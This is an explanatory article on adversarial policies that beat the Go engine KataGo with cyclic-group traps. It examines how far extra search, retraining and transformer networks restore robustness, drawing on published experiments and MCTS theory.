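The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, but that doesn't prove that KataGo evaluates cyclic groups better. The win rate could also fall because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately, faces an opponent unlike those it trained against, or gets fewer cyclic groups to attack.

All three causes affect how a game reaches its critical moment, so Wang and colleagues started from that moment. They took positions from games KataGo had lost, at a point where one move would still have saved it, and had KataGo choose again with more visits. The adversary plays no further part in this test, so its predictions and training can't influence the result.

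### Choosing the positions

The first ten positions come from games against the older version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. KataGo used 1,600 visits per move in these games and had the passing rule switched on. In each game, the team's Go expert looked for the last position from which KataGo would still win if both sides played their best moves.

The expert kept only positions with fairly clear right and wrong moves. Many positions also offer moves that only delay the decision. KataGo can make a threat elsewhere on the board that the adversary has to answer, and then KataGo faces the same choice two moves later. If a position has many such moves, it is hard to tell whether a given search has detected the danger.

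The researchers reran each position with 5,000 to 500,000 visits and noted KataGo's top-ranked move. They classed the move as correct if it should win the game, losing if it should lose the game, and inconclusive if it only postponed the decision.

### Ten positions, up to 500,000 visits

| Visits | Correct | Inconclusive | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
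| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The first row contains only losing moves because the researchers chose positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 visits. Extra search clearly helped in the other rows, and KataGo found a correct move in eight of the ten positions by 500,000 visits. In one of the other two, it chose a losing move at every setting. In the last, it switched from a losing move to an inconclusive one at 50,000 visits and did not improve with more, so it might or might not have saved the group.

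The improvement was not perfectly steady. KataGo gave five correct answers at both 50,000 and 100,000 visits, but one position went from losing to correct between those settings and another went from correct to inconclusive. The second position was correct again at 250,000 visits. KataGo did not return to the losing move there. After a threat and its answer, the saving move is probably still available, so the search may rate the threat and the saving move almost equally and choose either. The researchers did not account for randomness in KataGo's search, so a second run could change some of the answers.

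Wang and colleagues point out that these amounts of search are practical. At the 6,500 visits per second that a forum user reported for a consumer graphics card, 500,000 visits take about 77 seconds. But KataGo passes the best humans in ordinary play at around 128 visits, and half of the ten positions took more than 50,000 visits to solve, about 400 times as many.

### Six traps of three moves

The researchers also measured the length of each trap, or "moves-to-capture", by counting the moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture of the ring along the fastest possible sequence. The real games did not always show this length, since KataGo sometimes resigned before the capture, and the adversary sometimes waited because the ring could no longer escape.

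Delaying moves made the count harder. The researchers included only the ones that KataGo played. Including every possible delay would have added moves that made no difference to the search, and leaving them all out would have dropped some that KataGo had rated worth playing.

The researchers drew a random sample of 25 games that the older adversary had won. In six of these, the trap was only three moves long. They reran those six positions with more visits, as they had done with the first ten. KataGo found a correct move in five of them with 500,000 visits or fewer. In the sixth, it failed at every setting, so they tried higher visit counts. It still failed with one million visits but found the correct move with both 2.5 million and ten million.

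Short traps therefore don't seem able to fool KataGo when it searches millions of positions. However, length is only a rough guide to difficulty. All six traps were three moves long, but one took more than twice as much search as any other.

### Five positions that a billion visits did not solve

KataGo did far worse on positions that it had already lost with a large search. *Adversarial policies in Go* provides the records of five games in which the final version of the adversary beat KataGo when KataGo was using one million visits per move. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits at the critical position in each game, and it still failed to find the correct move.

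At 6,500 visits per second, a billion visits would take about 43 hours for a single move. No one would play Go this way, so the test mainly shows whether search can overcome the blind spot when computing time hardly matters. In these five positions it could not, even with 100 times as many visits as the largest searches the researchers used in full games.

KataGo lost the five games by 97.5 to 189.5 points, so its mistakes were large. A difference that big should make it easy for the search to tell right moves from wrong ones once it has found what each leads to. After a billion visits, KataGo's estimates still did not reflect the coming loss of the ring.

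The five positions show that such traps exist, but not how common they are. The site presents them as positions where KataGo failed, so they can't give a failure rate. KataGo lost 41 of its 50 games at one million visits, and the other games could include many easier positions.

### Longer traps against a stronger search

Wang's team also tested whether the traps that beat a large search differed in length from those that beat a small one. They compared the 25 games from the older adversary, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits, with a random sample of 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits. They replaced one game because it contained an unusually complicated triple ko, in which the players can keep retaking single stones in three places.

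The traps averaged 6.36 moves in the games at 1,600 visits and 8.36 moves at ten million, with standard deviations of 2.87 and 2.69. If the true averages were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.0143). The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the difference, calculated from these figures, runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. No trap in the games at ten million visits was shorter than five moves. The expert also found the positions in these games more complex, with more plausible moves to consider.

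Wang and colleagues think that the adversary learned to prefer longer traps while it trained against victims with more search. They also consider another explanation, that KataGo at ten million visits escapes the shorter traps, so the games it loses contain mostly long ones. They argue that this effect can't be large because the adversary won 76.7% of its games at that setting. (Their main results give 72%.)

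That argument seems too strong. Suppose KataGo had escaped exactly the shortest quarter of the traps, and trap lengths followed a bell curve with about the spread the researchers measured. The average trap length in the games it lost would then rise by more than one move, which is over half the observed difference. This is an extreme case, since KataGo probably escaped some long traps too, but it means we can't tell from the comparison how much the adversary learned.

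The comparison also changed both the version of the adversary and the amount of search KataGo used. Games between the final adversary and KataGo at 1,600 visits would have helped separate the two effects. If the final adversary had set long traps in those games too, even though short ones would have been enough, KataGo's search could not have been the reason for the traps' length.

Under either explanation, the traps that still work against a large search tend to be longer, as expected if search catches the short ones. Even a gap of two moves is substantial, because each extra move multiplies the number of sequences the search has to consider.

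### Why search solved the older traps and not the newer ones

Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from how the adversaries were trained. The older adversary trained against victims with at most 256 visits, so a trap that 50,000 visits would expose still worked, and training did not push the adversary towards better-hidden ones. The final adversary trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits. It lost games when the victim's search found the trap, and this pushed it towards traps that were harder to find.

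| | Ten clear positions | Six three-move traps | Five later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's visits in the lost game | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 million |
| Most visits in the adversary's training | 256 | 256 | 131,072 |
| Most visits in the rerun | 500,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Positions solved | 8 | 6 | 0 |

KataGo solved eight of the ten clear positions with at most about 310 times the original search, but none of the five later positions with 1,000 times the original search. The later positions came from games with a larger search, and by definition KataGo could not solve them with one million visits, so it needed more visits to solve them. That alone does not explain why they were harder, because their search was also increased by a much larger factor.

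The same is true when search is measured against the adversaries' training. The largest search in the ten clear positions was about 2,000 times as large as any the older adversary had trained against, while a billion visits is about 7,600 times the final adversary's limit. The later traps still worked at that higher multiple, so traps don't all fail once the search exceeds the training limit by some fixed factor. The final adversary seems to have found traps that still work against searches many times larger than any in its training.

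An adversary can also find such traps without training against a large search. Tseng and colleagues discuss six adversaries that were trained to beat newer or specially retrained KataGo networks and never faced more than 512 visits in training. Three still worked against large searches, and one of these won 42% of its games against a victim with 65,536 visits. The other three did not, including one that won 91% of its games against 512 visits but only 5% against 4,096.

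The researchers suggest that total training compute may explain the difference, or that the starting point and course of training matter. Several of the successful adversaries started from versions that could already beat a victim with many visits, which may have steered them away from fragile strategies, but two of the six don't fit this pattern. The number of visits used in an adversary's training therefore doesn't reliably predict how much search its traps can withstand, so a defender can't work out a safe amount of search from that number alone.

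### What 21 positions can support

The three sets add up to 21 positions, far too few for precise estimates. KataGo solved 13 of the 16 older positions with 500,000 visits or fewer. If these were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 54% to 96%. But they weren't chosen at random. The expert picked the first ten for their clear answers, and the researchers picked the other six for their short traps. KataGo might do better or worse in positions where it can keep postponing the decision.

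The results also depend on the judgment of one expert, a 6-dan amateur on the research team, who decided which position was KataGo's last chance and which moves would win. This matters most in the five later positions, where the expert disagreed with an engine that had searched a billion positions. KataGo's original moves did lead to heavy losses, which supports the expert to some extent but does not prove that the suggested moves would have won. Anyone can check, because the game records and KataGo's network are public. Rerunning the 16 older positions with 500,000 visits each would take about 20 minutes at the speed given above.

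A correct first move does not guarantee a win, because KataGo still has to follow it up correctly against an adversary that may set another trap. The researchers reran only single positions and did not continue the games from there.

Because every position came from a lost game, the test could show search correcting mistakes but not causing them. Testing whether a larger search sometimes gives up a correct move would have required positions that KataGo had handled well with 1,600 visits. Those positions would also have shown how much of the improvement at 5,000 visits was luck, since some of the original mistakes might have disappeared if KataGo had searched again with 1,600 visits. The one position that went from correct to inconclusive at 100,000 visits suggests that a larger search can give up a correct move, at least in a mild form.

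The test also favored the defender, because the researchers knew which move had decided each game and could spend all the extra search on that one position. During a game KataGo can't tell which move will be decisive, and its estimate of its chances usually gives little warning, so it would have to search that much on every move. Searching 500,000 visits takes 77 seconds a move, which would add up to more than three hours in a game where KataGo makes 150 moves.

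## Why a wrong evaluation can survive millions of visits

Five positions stayed unsolved after a billion visits, although the team's expert had found a winning move in each. This is because the search depends heavily on the network. The search applies the rules of Go and averages estimates, but every estimate comes from the network, except where a game ends. It also uses the network's priors to decide which positions to look at. A search can therefore correct a wrong evaluation only by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly, and the network's mistakes can keep the search away from those positions.

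### Where a correction has to come from

If the network rates every position that the search adds after a move at 0.99, the move's average is 0.99 after 100 visits and after 100 million. More visits average out errors that vary randomly between positions, but not an error that every position in the tree shares.

In the pass games, the search escaped the error quickly because the end of the game was two moves away. The cyclic games often last another hundred moves after the decisive mistake, so the search can't reach the end and depends on the network for a correct estimate. KataGo's developer, David Wu, discussed this weakness in a comment on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He thinks the network adds up liberties by passing counts from stone to stone, so around a ring it counts the same liberties more than once. He found that the error disappears when he edits a position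 to break the ring, even if he keeps the other tactically important features.

The search therefore gets reliable estimates only once the ring has been captured or is about to be. In the game at 4,096 visits that FAR AI describes, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed below 1% from the capture until the end. A search that reaches the capture will evaluate the position as lost, but one that stops a few moves earlier adds more estimates of 0.99 to the average.

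The search also tests some errors much more thoroughly than others. At KataGo's turns it follows moves with high values, so a move that the network overrates gets many visits, and the search has a good chance of finding the flaw. At the adversary's turns it follows moves with low values for KataGo. If the network doesn't detect the danger in a move that helps surround the ring, the move's value for KataGo stays too high, and only its prior can draw visits to it.

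That prior is usually low too, because the policy head learns from earlier searches. According to KataGo's documentation, training can reinforce this. If the search consistently undervalues a tactic, more and more of the training games repeat the mistake, and the prior of the right move falls towards zero.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that KataGo plays elsewhere instead of saving its ring, and that the adversary then needs k moves to capture it. Suppose also that KataGo's network gives each of those moves a prior of 0.05 and rates every position along the way at 0.99.

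Since all moves look equally good, the first term of the selection score is the same for each, and the search ends up equalizing the second term across moves. That term is proportional to a move's prior divided by one plus its visits, so the visits settle in proportion to the priors. Each overlooked move then receives one-twentieth of the visits that reached the position before it. Out of N visits, the whole line receives N × 0.05^k.

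If KataGo has only one sensible reply at each of its turns, with a prior of 0.95, six such replies together reduce the visits that reach the end of the line by only about a quarter. The number of overlooked moves matters much more than the length of the line. This may partly explain why one of the six three-move traps took so much more search than the others.

| Overlooked moves | Visits for the first look, prior 0.05 | Visits for 100 looks, prior 0.05 | Visits for 100 looks, prior 0.005 |
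|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 3 | 8,000 | 800,000 | 800 million |
| 4 | 160,000 | 16 million | 160 billion |
| 6 | 64 million | 6.4 billion | 6.4 quadrillion |

The formula applies only until the search finds the loss. The first visit that reaches the capture returns a low value, and the search then favors that capture whenever it reaches the preceding position. The search therefore speeds up and may need fewer than 100 looks. But a single look is rarely enough, because one low estimate hardly changes an average that contains thousands of high ones.

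The traps that beat KataGo at ten million visits averaged about eight moves, roughly half of which would be the adversary's. In the example, four overlooked moves would take 16 million visits. That is close to ten million, but the similarity means little because the example's prior of 0.05 is made up.

### Why the real cost can be higher

Some correct moves have priors far below 5%. KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which an older version of the network had a blind spot, and the correct move had a prior of 0.11%, 0.03% or 0.008%. These were still higher than the priors of almost all other moves. A search would need about 330,000 visits to give 100 of them to a move with a prior of 0.03%, and about 1.1 billion if two such moves came in a row. If the traps in the five unsolved positions contained two such moves in a row, a billion visits would not have been enough.

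An engine that considers itself far ahead may also spread its visits thinly. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one participant argued that KataGo considers dozens of moves at once when its lead is extreme. Another tried a position from one of the lost games and reported that KataGo gave every move on the board at least 50 of 10,000 visits. He had turned off a display setting that widens the search for human users and could have caused the spread. The test covered one position with one network, and only KataGo's own choice of move. If the adversary's moves also received about 0.5% of the visits each, the last column of the table would apply, and three overlooked moves would take 800 million visits.

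The example also assumes that KataGo's replies are forced, but a player who seems to be winning often has many acceptable moves. To establish that the position is lost, the search has to refute each of them separately. KataGo has three turns between the adversary's four overlooked moves. With five equally attractive replies at each turn, there would be 125 lines to refute, and looking at each one 100 times would take two billion visits instead of 16 million.

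The same thing happens at the root. Once the search finds that one move elsewhere loses the ring, it tries the next one, which still looks like a 99% win.

### How long an average takes to turn

Even after the search finds the refutation of a move, the old estimates remain in that move's average. Suppose KataGo has put M visits into playing elsewhere, all of which returned 0.99, and the saving move stands at 0.90. If every later visit returns a loss, scored as 0, the average after x more visits is 0.99 × M / (M + x), which falls below 0.90 once x exceeds 0.1 × M. After a million misleading visits, the search needs another 100,000 visits to the refuted move to bring its average down to 0.90.

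The delay depends on how good the saving move looks. In many ring positions the network rates KataGo as winning whatever it plays, so the saving move might be rated 0.98, and 10,000 visits would be enough. If the saving move gave up a lot of territory and was rated 0.50, the search would need almost a million more. These figures are minimums, because visits don't all return losses until the averages further down the tree have turned against KataGo.

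KataGo also carries old estimates from one turn to the next. According to its example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, the engine keeps the part of its search tree that still applies after both players have moved, and counts those visits towards its limit. An engine with a limit of 200 visits that keeps 50 from the previous turn makes only 150 new ones. If the 50 old visits wrongly returned 0.99, they continue to raise the average.

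But averaging can't explain the five positions that KataGo failed to solve with a billion visits. If the million-visit searches in the lost games had already been finding losses, a few million more visits should have brought the averages down to a loss. The larger searches probably did not reach the capture often enough, or did not reach it after every alternative that looked good.

### What KataGo does besides averaging

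KataGo's search is more refined than the plain version above, and its documentation describes several corrections. One of them, which the developers call subtree value bias correction, targets repeated mistakes of the kind that the cyclic attack exploits. It works in three steps:

1. At each position with further moves below it, the program compares the network's estimate with the average that the search later found below that position. The difference is the observed error.
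2. It groups positions that share the same last two moves and the same pattern of stones in the 5 by 5 area around the last move. It also takes into account which of those stones could be captured at once and whether the rules forbid an immediate recapture.
3. It shifts the network's estimate for every position in a group by 35% of the group's average error.

Suppose the network rates a position at 0.99 and the search below it finds an average of 0.19. The error is 0.80, so other positions in the same group lose 0.28, which lowers a rating of 0.99 to 0.71. If the same trap appears in a thousand branches, the search doesn't have to discover it from scratch in each one.

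In ring positions, the correction starts only after some branch has reached the loss, so it does not speed up the first discovery. Because the group depends on the last two moves, the same tightening move falls into a different group when KataGo has just played elsewhere. A group can also mix branches in which KataGo has already defended the ring with branches in which it hasn't, if the defending stone lies outside the 5 by 5 area. The average error would then be too small for the dangerous branches.

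Another correction weights each visit by its expected error. The network predicts how far its estimate is likely to be from what a search would conclude a few turns later, and the program counts uncertain estimates as less than one visit and confident ones as more. The developers report that the predicted error is low in calm positions and rises when fights break out. This helps in ordinary tactics, but in a blind spot the network is confident and wrong. If it treats a surrounded ring as settled, each wrong estimate may count for more than one visit.

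KataGo also adjusts the constant α in the selection score. It raises α when the results of visits vary widely, so the search explores more, and lowers α when they agree, so small differences between moves affect the search more. If every estimate in the tree is wrong in the same way, the results agree, and a move that looks slightly worse than the others would get even fewer visits.

Both changes came in a June 2021 release, before the 2022 attacks. Together they made KataGo about 75 rating points stronger, and bias correction added another 30 to 60. In ordinary play, all these corrections combined add less strength than one doubling of visits, which is worth nearly 150 points. Their effect on cyclic positions could be larger or smaller.

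An engine can also choose its move by a cautious lower estimate of each move's value, which is the average minus a margin that shrinks as visits accumulate. A saving move with 50,000 good visits can then be chosen over a move with a million visits and a falling average. An engine that played its most-visited move would keep playing elsewhere until the saving move had collected more visits, which could take another million in the averaging example. The lower estimate can't help while both averages are still 0.99. A user in the forum thread *KataGo Parameters* (2023) recalled that internal tests had shown higher ratings with this setting.

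In June 2023, KataGo's developers added a policy head trained mainly on positions where the player to move did surprisingly well over the next few turns. The search uses this "optimistic" head for both sides, which can raise low priors on surprising tactics and makes the search more likely to try them. The change added 40 to 90 rating points. The 2022 network did not have this head, and the head can only learn surprises that occur in self-play, where large rings are very rare.

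### What KataGo reports while it is losing

If this mechanism is right, KataGo's estimate should stay high until its search can reach the capture, and then collapse. With 4,096 visits and a prior of 0.05 on each overlooked move, about 200 visits get past one such move, ten get past two, and hardly any get past three. The search would therefore find a capture one overlooked move away but often miss one that is three away. This matches the lost games, in which KataGo's estimate usually collapsed only just before the capture.

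Wang and colleagues also measured the error over whole games. At each turn, they compared KataGo's forecast at 4,096 visits with the final result using cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If KataGo loses, a 99% forecast of a win gives an error of about 4.6, while a 50% forecast gives about 0.7. In games that the adversary won, the error was well above its self-play level for most of the game and approached that level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

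The adversary's own forecasts in the same games changed much more slowly and were less confident. Its network is far smaller than KataGo's, so size alone probably doesn't determine whether a network predicts such captures.

In the game at 4,096 visits, KataGo's estimate swung during a ko fight. In a ko, each player can retake a single stone, but the rules forbid retaking it immediately. The player who wants to retake it first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Each threat and answer adds moves before the capture of KataGo's ring. The estimate probably swung because the search could reach the capture when the adversary had just taken the ko, but not when KataGo still had threats to play. Some swings may have reflected real changes in the position, because a mistake in a ko fight can change who is winning. But KataGo still put its chance of winning at 99% five moves before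 it lost the ring.

This false confidence can also reduce the search. The example configuration file sets KataGo to use only 40% of its normal search when its estimated chance of winning is above 95%, so that it plays faster against humans. The file's comments recommend switching this off for controlled matches with fixed computation. With the setting on, a limit of 10,000 visits gives only about 4,000 in the positions where the cyclic attack is under way.

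### What theory proves about selective search

The argument for search is correct that a search of this kind eventually finds the best move, but mathematicians have shown that this can take an extremely long time even when nothing is wrong with the estimates. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) analysed UCT, an earlier tree search that also adds a bonus for rarely visited moves. They constructed a chain of D steps, at each of which the program can either leave and collect a reward or continue. With 20 steps, the reward for leaving is 0.95 at the first step, 0.90 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. Only a program that continues all the way gets 1.

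The search quickly finds that leaving the chain at once gives a reward of 0.95, and the rewards it reaches further along are lower. Coquelin and Munos concluded that reaching the end takes at least a double exponential number of visits, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired an oversight in that proof and extended the result to the search of AlphaGo and its successors, whose selection score has the same form as KataGo's. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

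1. Consider the visit on which the search first reaches the end. On that visit it chose to continue at every step.
2. At each step, continuing had an average at least 1/D below the reward for leaving, because the search had so far seen only the poorer exits further on.
3. The second term of the selection score had to make up this gap. If m visits reached the step and n of them continued, m must be at least (n / (c × D))², where c is α times the prior.
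4. Near the end of the chain the numbers are small, and each step back towards the root only doubles the visits. Once n is well above (c × D)², each further step roughly squares them.

For 20 steps and c = 2, the paper's formula gives at least 2^256 visits, or about 10^77. (The paper gives 2^2048 for this case, which does not follow from the formula.) A brute-force search of every sequence of 20 two-way choices would take only about a million steps, far fewer than the selective search needs.

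The same squaring occurs in the worked example if the overlooked moves look slightly worse than the others instead of equally good. With α = 1, a prior of 0.05 and a gap of 0.05, an overlooked move gets about the square root of the visits to the position before it. Getting 100 visits past one such move therefore takes about 10,000 visits, past two about 100 million, and past three about 10^16.

The theorem concerns the worst case, a chain in which every step towards the best result looks like a mistake. Few positions in ordinary Go are like that, so the theorem doesn't show that KataGo needs anything like 10^77 visits to save a ring. The chain also has no opponent, although Coquelin and Munos say that their results extend directly to two players. The theorem is still relevant to adversarial play, because training an adversary amounts to looking for positions where the right line looks wrong.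 The rewards in the chain are exact, so in Go the network's errors add to the problem.

Orseau and Munos name one exception to the bound. In a game without chance, a program could refuse to visit a finished position twice, so each exit in the chain would be used up after one visit. This would hardly help KataGo in the middle of a game, because an unpromising branch there leads to far too many unfinished positions to be used up.

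Coquelin and Munos also proposed a safer search that explores much more near the root and has a far better worst-case guarantee. However, it divides its visits almost evenly between moves for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when one move is obviously better. With 200 legal moves per turn, Go has about 2.6 × 10^18 sequences of eight moves. KataGo can look far ahead with a few thousand visits because it skips nearly all of these sequences, and the adversary wins by playing one that it skipped.

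### When the network is only partly wrong

The same arithmetic makes search much more useful once the network improves a little. A participant in the forum thread on KataGo's rating asked whether the weaknesses of Go engines resemble those of image classifiers, where training on known attacks seems to protect only against very similar ones. He thought Go might be different because each attack so far had exploited a recognisable concept, such as passing or rings. The network would need only roughly the right idea, "and then search will fill in all the gaps and cracks".

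In the worked example, four overlooked moves with a prior of 0.05 each take 16 million visits. If training raised each prior to 0.20, the line would take 62,500 visits, about ten seconds of search on a consumer graphics card. A six-move line would take about 1.6 million visits instead of 6.4 billion. But training has to raise the prior of every move on the line. If three of the four priors rose to 0.20 and the fourth was only 0.0003, the search would need about 42 million visits, more than before the training.

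## Search in networks retrained to resist the attack

Once training has raised the priors of the moves in a refutation, search needs far fewer visits to find it. KataGo's developer began training the engine on cyclic positions soon after the attack became public, so the later networks can be used to test whether search protects better after such training. It does against the original adversary, which a few visits are almost enough to stop. But adversaries trained against the new networks still won between 27% and 56% of their games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

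Retraining began in mid-December 2022. David Wu picked positions by hand from games the cyclic-adversary played, and added contrasting versions in which the same group had more or fewer liberties. According to Wang and colleagues, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from one of these positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of rings.

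### A known attack and a little search

Retraining removed most of KataGo's weakness to the cyclic-adversary, and search removed nearly all of the rest. The adversary won all 50 of its games against the last network before the retraining, when that network used 200 visits per move. Against the network released in May 2023, it won 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 at 1,600 visits, so its true win rate at 1,600 visits was almost certainly below 1%.

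Tseng and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained KataGo more intensively. Starting from the 2022 network, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. When KataGo trained, it played 18% of its games against the adversary, using 300 visits per move, and the rest were ordinary self-play. The network after the ninth round, called v9, was about 107 rating points weaker than the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, but more than 1,000 points above the best humans.

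In each round of training, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against that round's adversary at 256 visits. At 16 visits it still lost a significant share, and with almost no search it remained vulnerable. During the ninth round, its win rate rose from 49% to 74% at 8 visits and stayed around 97% throughout at 300 visits. KataGo rarely reached a 100% win rate at any setting, although the adversaries play Go badly.

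### A yardstick for extra search

These results are weak evidence about how much search helps against an adversary that trains against the retrained network. To measure this, Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as the rate at which a victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim gets more computation per move. An engine's overall robustness is the slowest such rate across all the adversaries an attacker could use. They describe this definition as more speculative than their two others, which concern whether an engine makes losing blunders that a human would avoid and how much compute an attacker needs to train a winning adversary.

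The baseline is the victim's rate against a copy of itself that always uses the same number of visits, while the victim gets more and more. The copy has the victim's blind spots but has not been trained to exploit them, so the victim's progress against it shows how much extra search helps in ordinary play. The rate against the copy is also an upper limit on the victim's slowest rate across all possible opponents, because anyone who can attack the engine in these experiments can also run a copy of it.

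If each doubling of visits adds nearly 150 rating points, as it ordinarily does, the copy would win 50% of games at equal visits, about 30% when the victim has twice as many, 15% with four times as many, and 3% with 16 times as many.

Tseng and colleagues plotted how each adversary's win rate changes with the victim's visits, and did the same for the copy of the victim. The strongest adversaries' curves stay above the copy's, so the victim needs more search to beat them than to beat the copy. The researchers conclude that none of the retrained networks has strong inference-compute robustness.

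But the copy's curve is higher when the copy gets more visits, so an adversary could lie above the curve for one copy and below it for another. The rate of decline depends less on the copy's visits, and is easier to compare in rating points than in percentages, because a win rate close to 0% or 100% hardly moves even when one side improves a lot.

### New adversaries against the retrained networks

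The table shows how often the newly trained adversaries won, using 600 visits per move in every case. The two columns on the right are calculated from these win rates. One gives the win rate the adversary would have had against the larger search if KataGo had gained 150 points per doubling, and the other gives the points KataGo actually gained per doubling.

| Network | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with a larger search | Expected at 150 points per doubling | Points gained per doubling |
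|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 2% | 54 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 6% | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% | 37 |
| v9 | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits | 4% | 30 |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 visits | – | – |

More search helped every network in the first four rows, but at less than half the usual rate. The 2022 network, which had no training on cyclic positions, gained about 41 points per doubling between 4,096 and ten million visits. Two of the retrained networks gained somewhat more and two somewhat less, so there is no clear sign that retraining makes each extra visit more useful against a new adversary.

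The estimates are rough. The result at 100,000 visits is based on seven wins in 40 games, so the true win rate could be from about 7% to 33%, and the gain per doubling from about 20 to 90 points. The figure for the 2022 network also covers much larger searches, where extra visits may add less strength in ordinary play too.

Wang and colleagues adapted their cyclic-adversary to the May 2023 network by training it for another 1,155 GPU-days, mostly against that network and an earlier one, with up to 2,048 visits. The new adversary still captures rings, but in the sample game they show, the ring is in the middle of one side of the board instead of a corner. The extra training made the adversary more specialised, and its win rate against the 2022 network dropped from 97.3% to 55.8%.

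The researchers stopped training the adversary because of a conference deadline, while its win rate was still rising. From "rough eyeballing" of the curve, they estimated that it might have passed 90% at 4,096 visits after about 10,000 GPU-days. They took this as a sign that retraining had increased the compute needed to attack KataGo, and thought that much more retraining might push the requirement beyond what an attacker could obtain.

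The next two KataGo networks don't support that hope. The December 2023 network had received over three times as much training with cyclic positions as the May 2023 one. Tseng and colleagues attacked it with continuous-adversary, which started from the May 2023 adversary and trained for 1,098 GPU-days against a series of KataGo releases. Its rings nearly always have the same shape inside. The researchers suspect that the retraining left fewer reliable attacks, which pushes an adversary towards a narrow one.

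In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the adversary's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained big-adversary, named after its large, oblong rings, which also started from the May 2023 adversary. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate had not levelled off, but they stopped training because continuing against larger searches would have required much more compute.

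The table doesn't show that KataGo became more vulnerable between December 2023 and May 2024, because big-adversary also beat the December network more often than continuous-adversary did at 65,536 visits, by 35% to 27%. The researchers think that continuous-adversary happened to learn a narrow attack that was hard to improve. Each figure therefore depends on which adversary the training found and is a lower limit on how often the network can lose.

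Continuing the same alternating process produced a9, the adversary that beat v9. It trained for 1,005 GPU-days against opponents using at most 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It also won 66% of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, without having trained against that network. Those two results imply that the network gained about 54 Elo points per doubling of visits, in line with the table.

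### Networks that use transformers

Older Go networks are convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. A transformer can relate distant points directly, which might help it judge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained their vision transformer from scratch with KataGo's self-play method, then trained the cyclic-adversary against it for another 409 GPU-days, with up to 2,048 visits. The adversary won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Before the extra training, it had won 2.5% at 512 visits.

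The researchers estimate that the transformer is only slightly stronger than the best humans at that setting, so the 78% figure doesn't describe an engine far above human level. But it does show that a search of tens of thousands of positions per move can miss the capture of a ring when the underlying network misjudges it.

The researchers also built a ring position on an 11 by 11 board that is winning for Black. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% over ten trials. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered this to 1.7%. With the ring intact, raising the search to 2,048 visits lowered it to 6.5%, so four times as much search corrected this error. However, an adversary selects positions where a larger search still fails, and a position built by hand may not be one of them.

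Results for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks are more encouraging but harder to interpret. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a ten-block convolutional network with a ten-block mixed network containing three transformer blocks. They trained both on a million games between strong human players, with no special training on rings. Each network then played 30 games against the cyclic-adversary from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its 720 games, and the mixed network lost 23.9%.

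Ju and colleagues do not give the number of visits for these games or show how the results change with more search, so it is unclear whether the mixed network gains more from each visit or just starts from a better evaluation. The adversary had trained only against KataGo. KataGo's May 2023 network did even better against that adversary, but then lost almost half of its games at 4,096 visits to a version of the adversary that had trained against it. Ju and colleagues think self-play training could improve the mixed network further, but they did not train a new adversary against it.

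### Exploits that fade

Tseng and colleagues trained three of the new adversaries, one against the December 2023 network and two against v9, that won most of their games when the networks used 512 visits, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. These adversaries lost their advantage within a few doublings of the visit count.

| Adversary | Victim | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate with more search |
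|---|---|---|---|
| Gift-adversary | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | falls sharply above 1,024 visits |
| Atari-adversary | v9 | 81% | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| Stall-adversary | v9 | 91% | 5% at 4,096 visits |

Between 512 and 4,096 visits, v9 gained about 270 points per doubling against atari-adversary and 300 against stall-adversary. KataGo gains less per doubling in ordinary play, even at small searches. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider the retrained networks fairly robust against these two adversaries. These gains do not raise v9's overall robustness, which depends on the opponent against which search helps least, and v9 does much worse against a9.

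The adversaries used 600 visits and their victims only 512, so they might have won by searching more. To check this, the researchers kept the victims at 512 visits and gave the adversaries fewer. The three adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of their games with 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% with no search. Search clearly helped the adversaries, but they did not need more of it than their victims to win.

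Gift-adversary sets up a position, without using rings, in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the rules forbid that move because it would recreate an earlier position. The delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo's network receives a marker for moves that this rule forbids, and giving up the two stones would gain nothing even without the rule.

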